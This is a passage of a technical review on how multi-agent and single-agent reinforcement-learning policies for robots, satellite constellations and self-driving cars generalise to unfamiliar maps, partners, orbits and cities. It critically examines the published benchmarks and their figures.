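| Level | Training | Test |
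|---|---|---|
| Easy | One map setting | The same setting with new starts and goals |
| Medium | One map setting | All 12 settings, with different obstacles and numbers of robots |
| Hard | Any maps except a reserved set of city streets | The reserved street maps, with new numbers of robots |

The 12 settings are six open grids with scattered obstacles and six mazes. Half have eight robots and half have 32. Only the hard level holds out a whole type of map from training. The medium level includes the setting used in training, so its average mixes familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

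The published success rates vary widely:

| Method | Open grids (%) | Mazes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 83.0 | 56.8 |
| Independent PPO | 41.0 | 21.3 |
| MADDPG | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Path planner without learning | 67.8 | 69.2 |

MADDPG, the best algorithm in SMARTS, was the worst of the six standard learning methods here. It had only 2 million training steps, compared with 20 million for the PPO methods. Another reason, according to Pshenitsyn and colleagues, is that its evaluator has to process the observations and actions of every robot at once, which becomes difficult as the group grows. An algorithm's advantage in one multi-agent task may therefore disappear in a task with more agents.

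The path planner did best in the mazes. It works out a route for each robot from the full map, so it doesn't depend on having trained in similar mazes. But it doesn't account for the other robots when it plans a route, and the robots sometimes collide in narrow passages.

Pshenitsyn and colleagues tested their policies on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks but did not report the results separately, so we can't calculate the map gap (how much performance falls on new maps). They also reported no scores for the hard level. CAMAR is still a sound way to test policies on new maps.

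All the robots in these tests used the same neural network. A robot trained with seven others might meet 31 in a test, which shows whether the policy can handle a larger group. The tests don't show whether it can handle robots that behave differently.

### Adapting to more aggressive drivers

Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026) kept the road fixed and changed the drivers in *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*. Their simulated car has to merge from a ramp onto a single-lane highway while interacting with eight other cars, four ahead of it and four behind.

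The team varied how much weight each of the eight cars placed on keeping its speed. A car with a high weight drives aggressively because it places less weight on keeping a safe distance. Each set of eight weights defines a task, so two tasks can have the same road but different drivers.

Their method, meta-learning, looks for a policy that can adapt quickly. Ordinary training improves a policy's score as it stands. Meta-learning improves the score the policy will have after a little practice on a new task. If θ stands for the numbers that define the policies of all nine cars, one step of practice on task m gives

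θ′ = θ + η · ∇Φ_m(θ)

Here Φ_m measures how well the cars do in task m, ∇Φ_m is the direction in which small changes to θ raise Φ_m fastest, and η sets the step size. Meta-training chooses the θ that gives the highest average value of Φ_m(θ′) over many tasks.

Yan and colleagues designed the rewards so that a single measure, Φ_m, works for all nine cars. When one car changes its policy, its own total reward and Φ_m change by exactly the same amount. Each car can therefore improve the shared measure by pursuing its own reward. Real drivers' interests may not align in this way.

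After about 10 steps of practice, the meta-learned policy matched a policy trained fully for the new task. When two aggressive cars approached from behind, followed by two cautious ones, the meta-learned policy let the aggressive pair pass and merged in front of the cautious pair. When all four were aggressive, it waited and joined behind them.

Yan and colleagues then ran 5,000 tests, with 100 starting positions in each of 50 tasks. They compared the meta-learned policy with one trained on a different task. They trained both policies further on the new task before testing them.

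| Measure | Meta-learned policy | Ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a collision | 0 | 6 |
| Average smallest distance to another car | 15.0 m | 13.2 m |
| Average speed | 12.2 m/s | 11.5 m/s |
| Average jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.64 m/s³ | 0.12 m/s³ |

The meta-learned policy kept a greater distance and drove faster, but its ride was less smooth. However, the jerk figure, 0.6424, is also the value the paper gives for the ordinary policy's average acceleration, so one of the two could be a copying error.

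The difference in collisions is small, about one test in 800. The paper doesn't break down the six collisions by task, so they could all have come from one or two difficult tasks.

The test is also not zero-shot, because the policy practises with a particular set of drivers in simulation before it has to merge among them. A car on a real ramp usually meets each group of drivers only once. The other eight cars also adapt during practice, so the experiment shows that a whole group can adjust quickly to new preferences, but not whether one car could adjust to drivers who aren't adapting too.

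### Holding out both maps and partners

These studies change different parts of the problem:

| Experiment | Maps in the test | Other agents in the test |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | Fixed layouts, or generated maps with no stated split | The cars that trained together |
| SMARTS | Three fixed scenarios | The learning cars, with or without random traffic |
| Neural MMO | Procedurally generated worlds | Opponents from other entrants |
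| CAMAR | New settings, and new map types at the hard level | More or fewer copies of the same policy |
| Highway merging | One fixed road | New driving styles, with joint practice |

Neural MMO comes closest to changing both the world and the other agents, but it is a competitive game, and its published results do not separate the effects of the two changes. None of the driving experiments holds out both maps and partners and reports the effect of each separately.

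Testing the two changes separately is not enough, because they can make each other worse. Suppose a policy has these success rates:

| | Familiar partners | Unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|
| Training maps | 95% | 80% |
| Held-out maps | 85% | 50% |

New maps alone lower the success rate by 10 percentage points, and new partners alone lower it by 15. With both changes, the policy in this example succeeds in only 50% of tests, compared with the 70% it would reach if the two losses added up. A car might recover from another driver's unexpected lane change on a familiar road, where it is already in a good position, but not on an unfamiliar bend.

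Researchers could run such a test in MetaDrive by training several groups of cars on one range of map seeds and reserving another range for testing. They could then place one car from each group among cars from the others, on both familiar and reserved maps. They would need to check the seeds, since Tetteh and Fleming found that their supposedly new MetaDrive maps were in the training set.

Partners should be chosen as carefully as maps. Groups trained with the same algorithm and rewards may behave similarly, even with different training seeds. A policy could do well among all of them and still fail among cars trained another way, so the reserved partners should include some trained with a different algorithm or controlled by hand-written rules.

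## Experiments with satellite constellations of changing size and task

Adding a satellite to a constellation mainly changes which targets are left to photograph. Researchers have therefore trained a policy on one satellite and copied it to a whole constellation, which would be risky with cars because each added car changes the traffic for every car around it. They have tested the copies in larger groups, in new orbits and with different ways of sharing information.

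### Starts that no policy can survive

The simplest result comes from the one-satellite scanning mission that Stephenson and Schaub used to demonstrate BSK-RL. They trained a policy with PPO for 50 million steps. It soon learned to keep the satellite alive by charging the battery and slowing the wheels, and it gradually spent more of each episode scanning. After about 17 million steps, it also managed downlinks better, so fewer episodes ended with full storage. By the end of training, the satellite survived all five orbits in 94.5% of episodes.

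BSK-RL drew new starting conditions for each episode, so the policy had little chance to memorise them. But the figure comes from training episodes, in which PPO varies its actions to explore. The finished policy might survive more often without that variation.

Stephenson and Schaub attribute the remaining 5.5% to a mix of poor resource management and hopeless starts, such as low power during an eclipse. The paper doesn't say how many failures had each cause, and the answer changes what the score means. Let u be the share of hopeless starts and q the share of survivable starts in which the policy keeps the satellite alive. Then

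survival rate = (1 − u) · q

If no start is hopeless, q is 94.5%. If 3% are hopeless, q is 97.4%. If 5.5% are hopeless, the policy is perfect.

A low starting charge alone probably doesn't make a satellite's failure unavoidable. The lowest starting charge is 60 watt-hours and the basic systems use 10 watts, so the battery could run them for six hours, while an eclipse lasts about half an hour. Failure would be unavoidable only if something else, such as fast reaction wheels, also drained the battery quickly.

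Hopeless starts can also create a false generalisation gap. Suppose 2% of training starts are hopeless, but 6% are hopeless in a test that uses only satellites with nearly empty batteries. A perfect policy would score 98% in training and 94% in the test, even though it generalises without any loss.

One success by any policy proves that a start is survivable, but when every available policy fails, a better one might still succeed. Researchers should therefore keep the difficult starts in the test and report two survival rates, one for all starts and one for those that at least one policy survived.

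### Copying one policy to every satellite

Training a constellation's satellites together is difficult because the number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of satellites. If each satellite has six options, four satellites have 1,296 joint actions and forty have about 10³¹. Herrmann, Vaz Carneiro and Schaub, in *Reinforcement Learning for the Multi-Satellite Earth-Observing Scheduling Problem*, avoided this by training on a single satellite. A search program tried many sequences of actions in the Basilisk simulator, and a neural network learned from the results to estimate how much reward each action would eventually bring.

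They then gave every satellite in a constellation a copy of the network. The satellites shared a list of targets and updates on which ones they had photographed, but each still acted to maximize its own reward.

In the first experiment, the team placed 5 to 30 satellites in five orbital planes. Total reward rose with the number of satellites, but reward per satellite fell because they competed for the same targets. Adding targets also increased reward, until storage space and ground-station passes limited how many pictures the satellites could send down.

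The second experiment spread 30 satellites over between 2 and 15 planes, and the number of planes had no consistent effect. The third tested unfamiliar orbits. During training, the longitude of the ascending node, the angle that sets how far an orbit's plane is turned around the Earth's axis, was always between 0 and 20 degrees. For this test, the team placed 21 satellites in 21 planes spread around the full circle. Satellites within the training range earned about as much reward as in training. Reward fell as the angle moved away from that range, was lowest between about 100 and 250 degrees, and rose again as the angle approached 360 degrees.

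Training a satellite policy on too few orbits is like training a driving policy on too few roads. The policy received the satellite's position and velocity relative to the rotating Earth, so an unfamiliar orbit produced unfamiliar combinations of inputs. Herrmann and colleagues suggest training on the full range of orbits or describing the satellite's position differently.

The orbit result helps explain why satellites in the first experiment's constellations earned much less than the single satellite did in training. Five evenly spaced planes are 72 degrees apart, so at most one of them could lie in the 20-degree training range. This doesn't explain why reward per satellite fell as the constellation grew, because the number of planes stayed the same.

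The authors call these results preliminary. Policies that considered only the next target earned about half as much in total as policies that considered two, three or four. The authors did not establish why, but they suspected either an error in how they distributed the targets or poor performance in unfamiliar orbits.

### What the satellites tell each other

In *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Satellite Agile Earth Observing Scheduling Under Various Communication Assumptions*, Herrmann, Stephenson and Schaub (2023) tested the same policy with no communication, free communication, and line-of-sight communication with and without relays. Each satellite made 45 decisions, one every six minutes, and earned most of its reward when it sent a picture to the ground.

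They first spaced 4 to 40 satellites evenly around one orbit at 500 km. The line of sight between neighbours had to clear the lowest 100 km of the atmosphere as well as the Earth. If R is the Earth's radius in kilometres, this requires at least

N = π / arccos((R + 100) / (R + 500)) ≈ 9.2 satellites

The simulations matched this calculation. Line-of-sight communication was no better than no communication with four or seven satellites, but worked as well as free communication with ten or more. Relays made no visible difference because a satellite mostly needs information about what its nearest neighbours have photographed.

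Satellites with free communication earned about 1.3 times as much reward as satellites with none, because they took fewer repeated pictures, which earn nothing. In the journal version of the study, *Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Earth-Observing Satellite Constellation Operations*, Herrmann, Stephenson and Schaub report that when 40 satellites shared 200 targets without communicating, less than 10% of their pictures showed a new target. With four satellites and 3,200 targets, the figure was about 90%.

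Even with free communication, 20% to 50% of the pictures taken by 40 satellites in crowded orbits were repeats. The satellites reported what they had done but not what they were about to do. A satellite covers about 24 degrees of its orbit in six minutes, and 40 satellites in one orbit are only 9 degrees apart, so several can choose the same target at once.

The team also tested several orbital planes with four satellites in each, too few for satellites in the same plane to communicate directly. With five or more planes, line-of-sight communication again matched free communication. With three planes, contact was intermittent, and this was the only case in which relays helped.

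The experiments also varied the density of targets. The satellite trained with the equivalent of about 1,000 targets spread over the globe and was tested with between 200 and 3,200. A safety program checked each satellite for tumbling, fast wheels, low power and nearly full storage, and overrode the policy's choice in 14 of the 16 possible combinations of these conditions. The results therefore describe the policy and the safety program together and don't show how well the policy alone would keep a satellite working.

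The journal version also compared the shared list with central planning, in which an optimisation program assigned each target to one satellite in advance. Central planning usually did better with 10 satellites or fewer in one orbital plane, and the shared list did better with 30 or more. If a satellite misses a target because it has to charge its battery, another can photograph it later from the shared list, whereas under the central plan no other satellite is assigned to it. The planner ignored power and storage, so one that accounted for them might have done better.

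Another comparison used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate schedules by combining and changing them. It scored lower than the learned policy in both four-satellite tests. However, Herrmann and colleagues say it probably needed more generations and a larger population, so it was a weak baseline.

### Sharing plans as well as results

*Quantifying the Optimality of a Distributed RL-Based Autonomous Earth-Observing Constellation* (Stephenson, Mantovani and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that addresses the repeated pictures directly. Each satellite announces its next target, and the others temporarily remove it from their lists. If the satellite gets the picture, they remove the target permanently. The team still trained the policy on a single satellite.

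The team tested four satellites in BSK-RL, either following one another at gaps of 0.1, 1 or 10 degrees or split between two orbital planes. They compared the satellites' reward with that of schedules from an optimisation program with a two-hour time limit. The program also gives an upper bound on the reward any schedule can earn.

When the four satellites flew in a line, the results were as follows:

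| Targets | Compared with the two-hour schedule | Compared with the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000, spread evenly | About equal | At least 90% |
| More than 5,000, spread evenly | Better | At least 90% |
| 300 to 3,000, in cities | At least 90% | At least 77% |

The upper bound is the safer comparison because the two-hour schedules got worse as the problem grew. In 3 of the 15 cases with 10,000 targets, the program found no reasonable schedule.

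City targets were harder for the policy because they come in dense clusters. With two orbital planes and many city targets, it earned as little as about 75% of the two-hour schedule's reward. The task was also simpler than in the earlier studies, since the policy's observations left out battery charge and storage. These results are good evidence that satellites can divide up targets without a central plan, but they don't show that the satellites could also manage their own battery charge and storage.

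### Wildfires and constellations of 4, 12 and 48 satellites

The targets in these tests stayed in place, but the wildfire study by Stephenson and Schaub gave the satellites targets that appeared without warning and changed in value. They fitted a statistical model to a global database of fires from 2002 to 2018. The model sets how many fires start each day (about 2,970 on average, varying with the season), where they start, how long they last and how much land they burn. Usually 3,000 to 10,000 simulated fires burn at once, many of them clustered in parts of South America and Africa.

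Each satellite's forward-looking instrument gives a rough estimate of a fire's intensity, rounded up to a whole number. A second instrument must point at a fire to photograph it, and the reward equals the fire's intensity at that moment. To discourage repeats, a second picture within 30 minutes earns only part of this:

reward = intensity × (minutes since the last picture / 30)

A satellite that photographs a fire of intensity 5 again after six minutes therefore earns 1, the same as for a new fire of intensity 1. Each satellite can store 50 pictures before it has to send them to the ground.

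Stephenson and Schaub first trained a base policy on one satellite for 6.4 million steps. They then fine-tuned it separately on two constellations, one with four satellites following each other at 20-degree intervals and the other with 12 satellites, four in each of three planes. They tested all three policies on a constellation not used in training, with 48 satellites in two planes.

| Test constellation | Gap between neighbours in a plane | Policy tuned on the string | Policy tuned on 12 satellites |
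|---|---|---|---|
| String of 4 | 20° | 18% better than the base policy | Shown only in a plot |
| 12 satellites | 90° | Shown only in a plot | No better than the base policy |
| 48 satellites | 15° | About 8% better | No better |

A satellite flying alone rarely passes over the same fire twice, so the base policy learned to rely on the rough estimates. In the string, each satellite passes over a fire about five minutes after the one ahead of it, and the string-tuned policy learned to use neighbouring satellites' exact measurements and return to the most intense fires. This behaviour also helped in the 48-satellite constellation, where neighbours are similarly close, but it is of little use when satellites are 90 degrees apart.

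The spacing between satellites therefore seems to matter more than their number. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the policy tuned on 12 satellites also had extra training and gained nothing. However, the paper describes only one training run for each policy, so we don't know how much the 8% would vary with another training seed.

The base policy still worked in every constellation, and Stephenson and Schaub conclude that interaction between the satellites improved performance but wasn't essential. This is limited evidence about other multi-agent problems, because a satellite that ignores its neighbours only wastes some pictures. Success with 48 copies of a satellite policy is not evidence that a driving policy trained alone would work in traffic, where ignoring other cars causes crashes.

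The fires in each test were new but came from the same model as the training fires. A stronger test would fit the model to the earlier years and use recorded fires from the later ones. The authors chose the formula for intensity themselves, so a fire agency might value the pictures differently.

### Harsher training and broken wheels

Stephenson and Schaub summarise a 2024 study in which they and two colleagues used BSK-RL to vary how challenging the simulated satellite and its environment were. They found that training in a more challenging environment may make a policy more tolerant of faults, though the summary gives no figures. This is plausible because a policy trained with little power to spare may keep a larger reserve when something breaks. Similarly, policies trained on slippery roads in the PGDrive friction experiment generalised better.

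The best way to test this idea would be to train one policy under normal conditions and another under harsh ones, then test both with and without faults. If the harsh training helped only when faults occurred, operators would have to weigh that benefit against any pictures lost in normal operation.

Nagano and Schaub (2025), in *Fault Resilience of Reinforcement-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling*, studied reaction-wheel faults in more detail. They tested a trained policy under a range of faults to find the points where its performance and safety declined. These thresholds are more useful to an operator than an average score because they show how badly a wheel can fail before someone has to take over from the policy.

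### Tests from outside the Boulder group

All the satellite results so far come from the Boulder group that develops BSK-RL. The group also chose the missions, the rewards and most of the comparisons, so work by other teams is a useful check.

Hady, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Multi-Satellite Earth Observation*, trained satellites together instead of copying one policy. In a simulation they call "near-realistic", they compared four methods from the PPO family: ordinary PPO; independent PPO; MAPPO, which adds a shared evaluator during training; and HAPPO, which can give each satellite its own policy and updates the policies one after another.

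The team found that multi-agent methods could balance imaging against battery and storage limits, even though each satellite's reward depended on the others. It compared how steadily the methods trained and how well they performed, not whether a policy trained for one constellation works in another.

*Towards Realistic Earth-Observation Constellation Scheduling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents AEOS-Bench, a benchmark that holds out both satellites and scenarios for testing. It runs on the team's own platform, which uses the Basilisk engine. Each scenario has 1 to 50 satellites and 50 to 300 imaging tasks, and tasks can appear or expire during the run.

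| Set | Scenarios | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 16,218 | 2,907 |
| Validation with familiar satellites | 64 | From the training set |
| Validation with unfamiliar satellites | 64 | 500 not used in training |
| Test | 64 | 500 with the properties of real satellites |

Comparing the two validation sets shows how much performance changes with unfamiliar satellites. The test set measures whether training on invented satellites prepares a scheduler for real designs, though still in simulation.

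Wang and colleagues used the benchmark to train AEOS-Former, a neural network that assigns a task to every satellite at each step. It is a central scheduler, unlike the copied policies from Boulder. It first learns from example schedules, then tries new scenarios in the simulator and adds its best schedules to the training data. A separate part of the network predicts which satellites can do which tasks.

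With unfamiliar satellites, AEOS-Former completed 35.42% of tasks and the baseline 35.35%, a negligible difference. Even if all 64 scenarios had the maximum of 300 tasks, it would amount to about 13 tasks out of 19,200. The difference in energy use is much larger, with AEOS-Former using 69 watt-hours and the baseline 141.

A completion rate of 35% is hard to interpret because some of the missed tasks may have been impossible. The 94.5% survival rate in BSK-RL has the same problem. The example schedules provide a partial check, since any task they complete must be possible.

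Wang and colleagues also kept only satellites that could point steadily. This removes failures that no scheduler could prevent, but it also means the benchmark doesn't cover satellites with poor pointing control. They then filtered the example schedules and had people review them. Scenarios with few satellites and many tasks are more common than others, possibly because good schedules are easier to produce for them. An average over the whole benchmark may therefore be a poor measure of performance on large constellations.

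The 2026 benchmark EOS-Bench instead creates new pairings of satellites and tasks for each training episode. The two designs complement each other because a scheduler could do well on new pairings of familiar satellites and still struggle with a satellite whose battery or turning speed it has never encountered.

### From simulation to orbit

None of these studies tested its policy on a satellite in orbit, and the methods they cite as used in operation are different. According to Herrmann and colleagues, the satellite companies Planet and Spire schedule their constellations with mathematical optimisation, and the Earth Observing One mission revised its plans on board by repairing the existing schedule.

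A learned policy may be able to run in orbit. Stephenson and colleagues report that theirs takes less than 10 milliseconds to choose an action on a modern processor. A satellite's computer would be slower, but the policy has many seconds between decisions. They also describe the control software in their simulation as flight-proven, so the simulation's model of how satellites turn has some basis in real missions.

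The main uncertainty is how a policy would respond to errors in the simulator. The Boulder experiments used Basilisk for both training and testing, and AEOS-Bench uses it too, so a mistake in its physics would affect both stages and go unnoticed. In the plan-sharing study, the satellites also received perfect information about their own position and movement. Researchers could partly test the effects of these errors without a launch by adding errors to the observations or by running a Basilisk-trained policy in a different spacecraft simulator.

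## Tests on recorded traffic and in unfamiliar cities

Researchers also load recorded maps and traffic into a simulator and run the policy there, because testing it on held-out roads from the same generator cannot show whether it can handle real ones. In the early MetaDrive experiments, the benefit of training on more generated roads did not carry over to recorded scenes. More recent policies, trained only on synthetic maps but at a far larger scale, have done well on real ones.

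### MetaDrive policies in Waymo scenes

In 2021, Li and colleagues imported scenes from the Waymo dataset into MetaDrive, using 1,000 for training and another 100 for testing. The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths. The team picked the test scenes by hand but drew the training scenes from the raw data.

Li and colleagues trained SAC policies on nine sets of real scenes, each a different size. Test success rose with the number of training scenes, as it had on generated roads. Policies trained on more than 100 scenes did slightly better in the test than in training. They suggest that noisy and invalid recordings lowered the training scores, so the difference is probably due to a cleaner test set.

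The PPO policies from the generated-road experiment were also run in the 100 real test scenes. Training on more generated roads did not improve their performance there.

These two results come from different algorithms, so a third experiment makes a cleaner comparison. The team trained SAC on five sets of 100 scenes. The sets were 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% real, and MetaDrive generated the remaining scenes. As the share of real scenes increased, success in the real test scenes rose, but training success fell, which suggests that real scenes are harder to learn.

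Because the total stayed at 100, every extra real scene replaced a generated one. The generated scenes may have done harm, or they may only have taken the place of real ones. Comparing 30 real scenes alone with the same 30 plus 70 generated ones would show whether generated roads help when there are few recordings.

Several of the same researchers found a similar failure a year later. Feng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *TrafficGen*, trained a neural network on 50,000 Waymo scenes to place vehicles on a real map and generate their paths. They then trained PPO policies in MetaDrive on 1,000 scenes of each of four kinds and tested them all in 100 real scenes. The table gives the average and spread across five training seeds.

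| Training roads | Training traffic | Success in real scenes (%) | Average collision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Recorded | 60 ± 11 | 3.65 |
| Real | Generated by the network | 62 ± 6 | 3.01 |
| Real | Generated by the network, with extra vehicles | 61 ± 4 | 2.14 |
| Generated by MetaDrive | Hand-written rules | 31 ± 4 | 2.82 |

Policies trained on MetaDrive's generated roads succeeded about half as often as the others. Their collision cost was lower than that of policies trained on recorded traffic, but episodes ended when a vehicle left the drivable area, which also lowers the cost.

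### Why more generated roads did not help

These results are compatible with the improvement on held-out generated roads. Suppose a share p of real scenes resembles something the generator can produce. If a policy succeeds in a share A of those scenes and a share B of the rest, its overall success rate is

success = p · A + (1 − p) · B

Training on more generated roads raises A but may not change B. If p is 20%, raising A from 50% to 90% adds only 8 percentage points in real scenes. On held-out roads from the generator, where p is 100%, the same improvement adds 40 points. B may even fall if the policy learns to rely on something that all the generated roads share, such as having three lanes, as every road in the PGDrive experiments did.

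This explanation does not specify which missing features matter most. The policy may have learned to depend on other drivers' reactions. MetaDrive's rule-driven cars brake for the ego vehicle, but the replayed Waymo vehicles did not.

This may have contributed to the 2021 result, but it does not explain the later one. In Feng and colleagues' test, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths but used IDM to control their speed, so they could slow down for the ego vehicle. Policies trained on generated roads still failed in 69% of scenes.

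Results for the 2026 self-play policies of Cornelisse and colleagues also suggest that other vehicles' reactions have a modest effect. At every training-set size, the policies' success rates in recorded and IDM traffic differed by at most three percentage points. With 50,000 training scenes, the car collided in 8.7% of runs in recorded traffic and 7.6% in IDM traffic.

Unrealistic traffic is another possible cause. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, replacing recorded traffic with generated traffic on real maps did not reduce success. But the network that generated the traffic was trained on recordings, so its traffic was probably fairly realistic. MetaDrive's scenes had both artificial roads and hand-written traffic rules, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Training with rule-driven traffic on real maps would separate them.

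### Between the Waymo and nuPlan datasets

A policy trained on one set of recordings can also fail on another. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) compared Waymo scenes with Boston scenes from nuPlan, a dataset that also covers Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The study used 5,000 training scenes and 1,000 test scenes from each dataset. The simulator (MetaDrive), observations, rewards and amount of training were the same for both.

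They trained five algorithms designed to limit collisions and road departures. Each had two versions, one of which included an extra network that predicted how soon such a failure would happen. Averaged over all ten versions, the success rates were:

| Training data | Tested on Waymo (%) | Tested on nuPlan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 84.7 | 68.0 |
| nuPlan | 72.1 | 74.7 |

Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that policies transferred better from Waymo to nuPlan than in the other direction. The success rates support this when policies are compared on the same test. Waymo-trained policies scored about 7 points below nuPlan-trained ones on nuPlan, while nuPlan-trained policies scored about 13 points below Waymo-trained ones on Waymo. But comparing each policy with its own score on the dataset it was trained on suggests the opposite, since the Waymo-trained policies lost 17 points and the nuPlan-trained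 ones lost only 3.

Comparing policies on the same test is fairer, because a difference in difficulty between the datasets then affects both. Off-road rates also support the authors' conclusion. Waymo-trained policies left the road in 12% of nuPlan scenes, compared with 18% for nuPlan-trained policies. In Waymo scenes, the rates were 18% and 30%, respectively.

The pattern did not hold for every algorithm. One nuPlan-trained policy succeeded in 90% of Waymo scenes, compared with 82% for its Waymo-trained counterpart. The study's significance tests compare policies with and without the extra network, so they don't show how much of the difference between the datasets is due to chance.

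Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute the better transfer to the greater diversity of the Waymo scenes, which had more vehicles (an average of 85, against 52 in nuPlan), longer routes and more intersections. These figures describe how busy and complex the scenes were, which differs somewhat from how varied they were. The nuPlan scenes also had almost twice as many pedestrians and came from a single city, and any of these differences could have affected the result.

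### From Boston to Singapore

If a policy does poorly in a new city, its developers can collect recordings of local drivers and retrain it on them. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests a cheaper method, NOMAD, which needs a lane-level map of the new city but no examples of local driving.

They first trained a policy to imitate human drivers in 3,200 nuPlan scenes from Boston. Without further training, it reached its goal in 42% of tests in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. NOMAD then placed simulated vehicles on Singapore's map, gave them goals, and trained the policy by self-play for a billion steps. Each vehicle earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. To keep the driving human-like, training maximised

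reward − 0.08 · D(π₀, π)

where π₀ is the original Boston policy, π is the new one, and D measures how far the new policy's choices have moved from the old one's.

The best versions reached their goals in 87% to 94% of tests, depending on when the team stopped training. The table shows why vehicles failed to reach their goals. NOMAD's figures are averages over five training runs. A few vehicles both left the road and collided, so they are counted in two rows.

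| Reason for failure | Boston policy (%) | After NOMAD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 36.0 | 0.9 |
| Collided | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Only ran out of time | 20.5 | 6.5 |
| All failures | 57.7 | 7.7 |

The team used the same reward and training settings for other pairs of cities. In the transfer from Singapore to Boston, NOMAD raised the success rate from 37% to 86%.

Much of this improvement probably came from better driving in general rather than from adapting to a new city. A policy trained to imitate 3,200 scenes from Singapore itself succeeded in only 55% of the Singapore tests, 13 points more than the Boston policy, whereas NOMAD added about 50 points.

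The local map still seems to matter. Wang and colleagues gave another policy the same imitation training and the same amount of self-play, but all of it in Boston. In Singapore, it did better than the original policy but much worse than NOMAD. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Boston self-play used recorded scenes and NOMAD's used generated ones.

NOMAD's success also suggests that training traffic doesn't have to look realistic. A simple classifier could tell its generated scenes from recorded ones almost perfectly. In half of the generated scenes, every vehicle was moving at the start, whereas in the typical recorded scene only half were. Neighbouring vehicles were typically 124 metres apart in generated scenes and 27 metres apart in recorded ones.

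This makes road shape a more likely explanation than unrealistic traffic for the older MetaDrive failure. But NOMAD's vehicles started from a policy that imitated people, so they may have driven more realistically than MetaDrive's rule-driven cars, even though they were initially placed in artificial positions.

The figure of over 90% has several limits:

- **The roads were familiar.** All of nuPlan's Singapore scenes come from one district, and the training and test scenes share its road network. The test held out the recorded traffic but not the roads.
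- **The other drivers were familiar too.** In the main test, the same policy controlled every moving vehicle, so the result does not measure the partner gap.
- **Success did not require a clean drive.** A vehicle succeeded if it came within two metres of its goal in nine seconds, even if it had hit something on the way.
- **Some information came from local recordings.** The team used them to estimate the density of traffic and the speed limits. Wang and colleagues say that traffic sensors and posted limits could replace them, and moderate errors in the density made little difference.

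### Large-scale training on synthetic maps

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that synthetic training does not generally fail. Its simulator, Gigaflow, randomly stretched, skewed and flipped eight synthetic maps with a total of 136 km of road. A single policy controlled all the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on each map, up to 150 at a time.

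Each agent had its own size and reward weights. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Agents could not observe each other's goals or reward weights, so the policy had to cope with many kinds of driver. It learned from more than a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion km of driving, without any human examples.

The team then tested the policy without further training on three benchmarks. CARLA uses synthetic towns with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator for the Waymo data) use real maps and recorded scenes. The policy beat the previous best result on all three, although many of the competing policies had each been built for one benchmark.

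The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The team judged nine of them unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor errors, and attributed four to pedestrians who did not react to the car and two to other vehicles running red lights. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the team considered five of the collisions avoidable and the policy's fault. These judgements come from the policy's own developers, but the full Waymax count is still less than one collision per 200 scenes.

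This result shows that a policy need not train on real maps to do well on them, which rules out the broadest reading of the MetaDrive experiments. It does not contradict the narrower finding that adding roads from MetaDrive's generator failed to help policies trained among rule-driven cars. Gigaflow used different maps, traffic and observations, and it trained for about 100,000 times as many steps as the PPO policies in the PGDrive experiment. Training policies on MetaDrive's roads at Gigaflow's scale would show whether the older failure came from the roads or from too little training.

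Wu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in July 2026 with their TerraZero simulator. They trained policies with the same method on five sources of maps, from five synthetic CARLA towns to hundreds of thousands of Waymo scenes, and tested each policy on Waymo and on four nuPlan cities. The policies' average safety scores ranged only from 0.722 to 0.740. Their average realism scores, which measure how closely simulated driving matches recorded human driving, ranged from 0.720 to 0.731. A policy trained only in US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore.

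Wu and colleagues credit the transfer to their randomisation of vehicles and rewards. This is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not include policies trained without randomisation. Policies with similar realism scores can also differ in success. In the NOMAD study, the policies that imitated Boston and Singapore drivers differed by only 0.02 in realism but by 13 points in success. The safety scores are better evidence that the policies transferred well, but they do not measure whether the cars reached their destinations.

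Self-play on one map does not guarantee good results elsewhere. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that policies trained only on a map of Tartu, Estonia, performed worse than Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax. The policies ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

### What a score on recorded scenes measures

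A benchmark built from recordings is still a simulation. Both nuPlan and Waymax use versions of IDM to control the other vehicles, so doing well on them does not necessarily show that a policy can drive among human drivers.

Wu and colleagues' comparison of nuPlan scores includes a car that follows the original human driver's path. It scored 82.1 out of 100 overall, compared with TerraZero's 94.2, and 85.7 on avoiding at-fault collisions. The real drivers surely did not crash that often. Their paths had been safe in the original traffic, but the simulated traffic moved differently.

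The choice of scenes also affects the result. PDM-Closed, a planner based on hand-written rules, scored 92.1 on a standard set of nuPlan scenes but 42 on InterPlan, which adds hazards such as construction zones, accidents and jaywalking pedestrians. TerraZero's score fell from 94.2 to 70.9. The scoring rules matter too. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan ignores red-light violations, so a policy can score well while running red lights.

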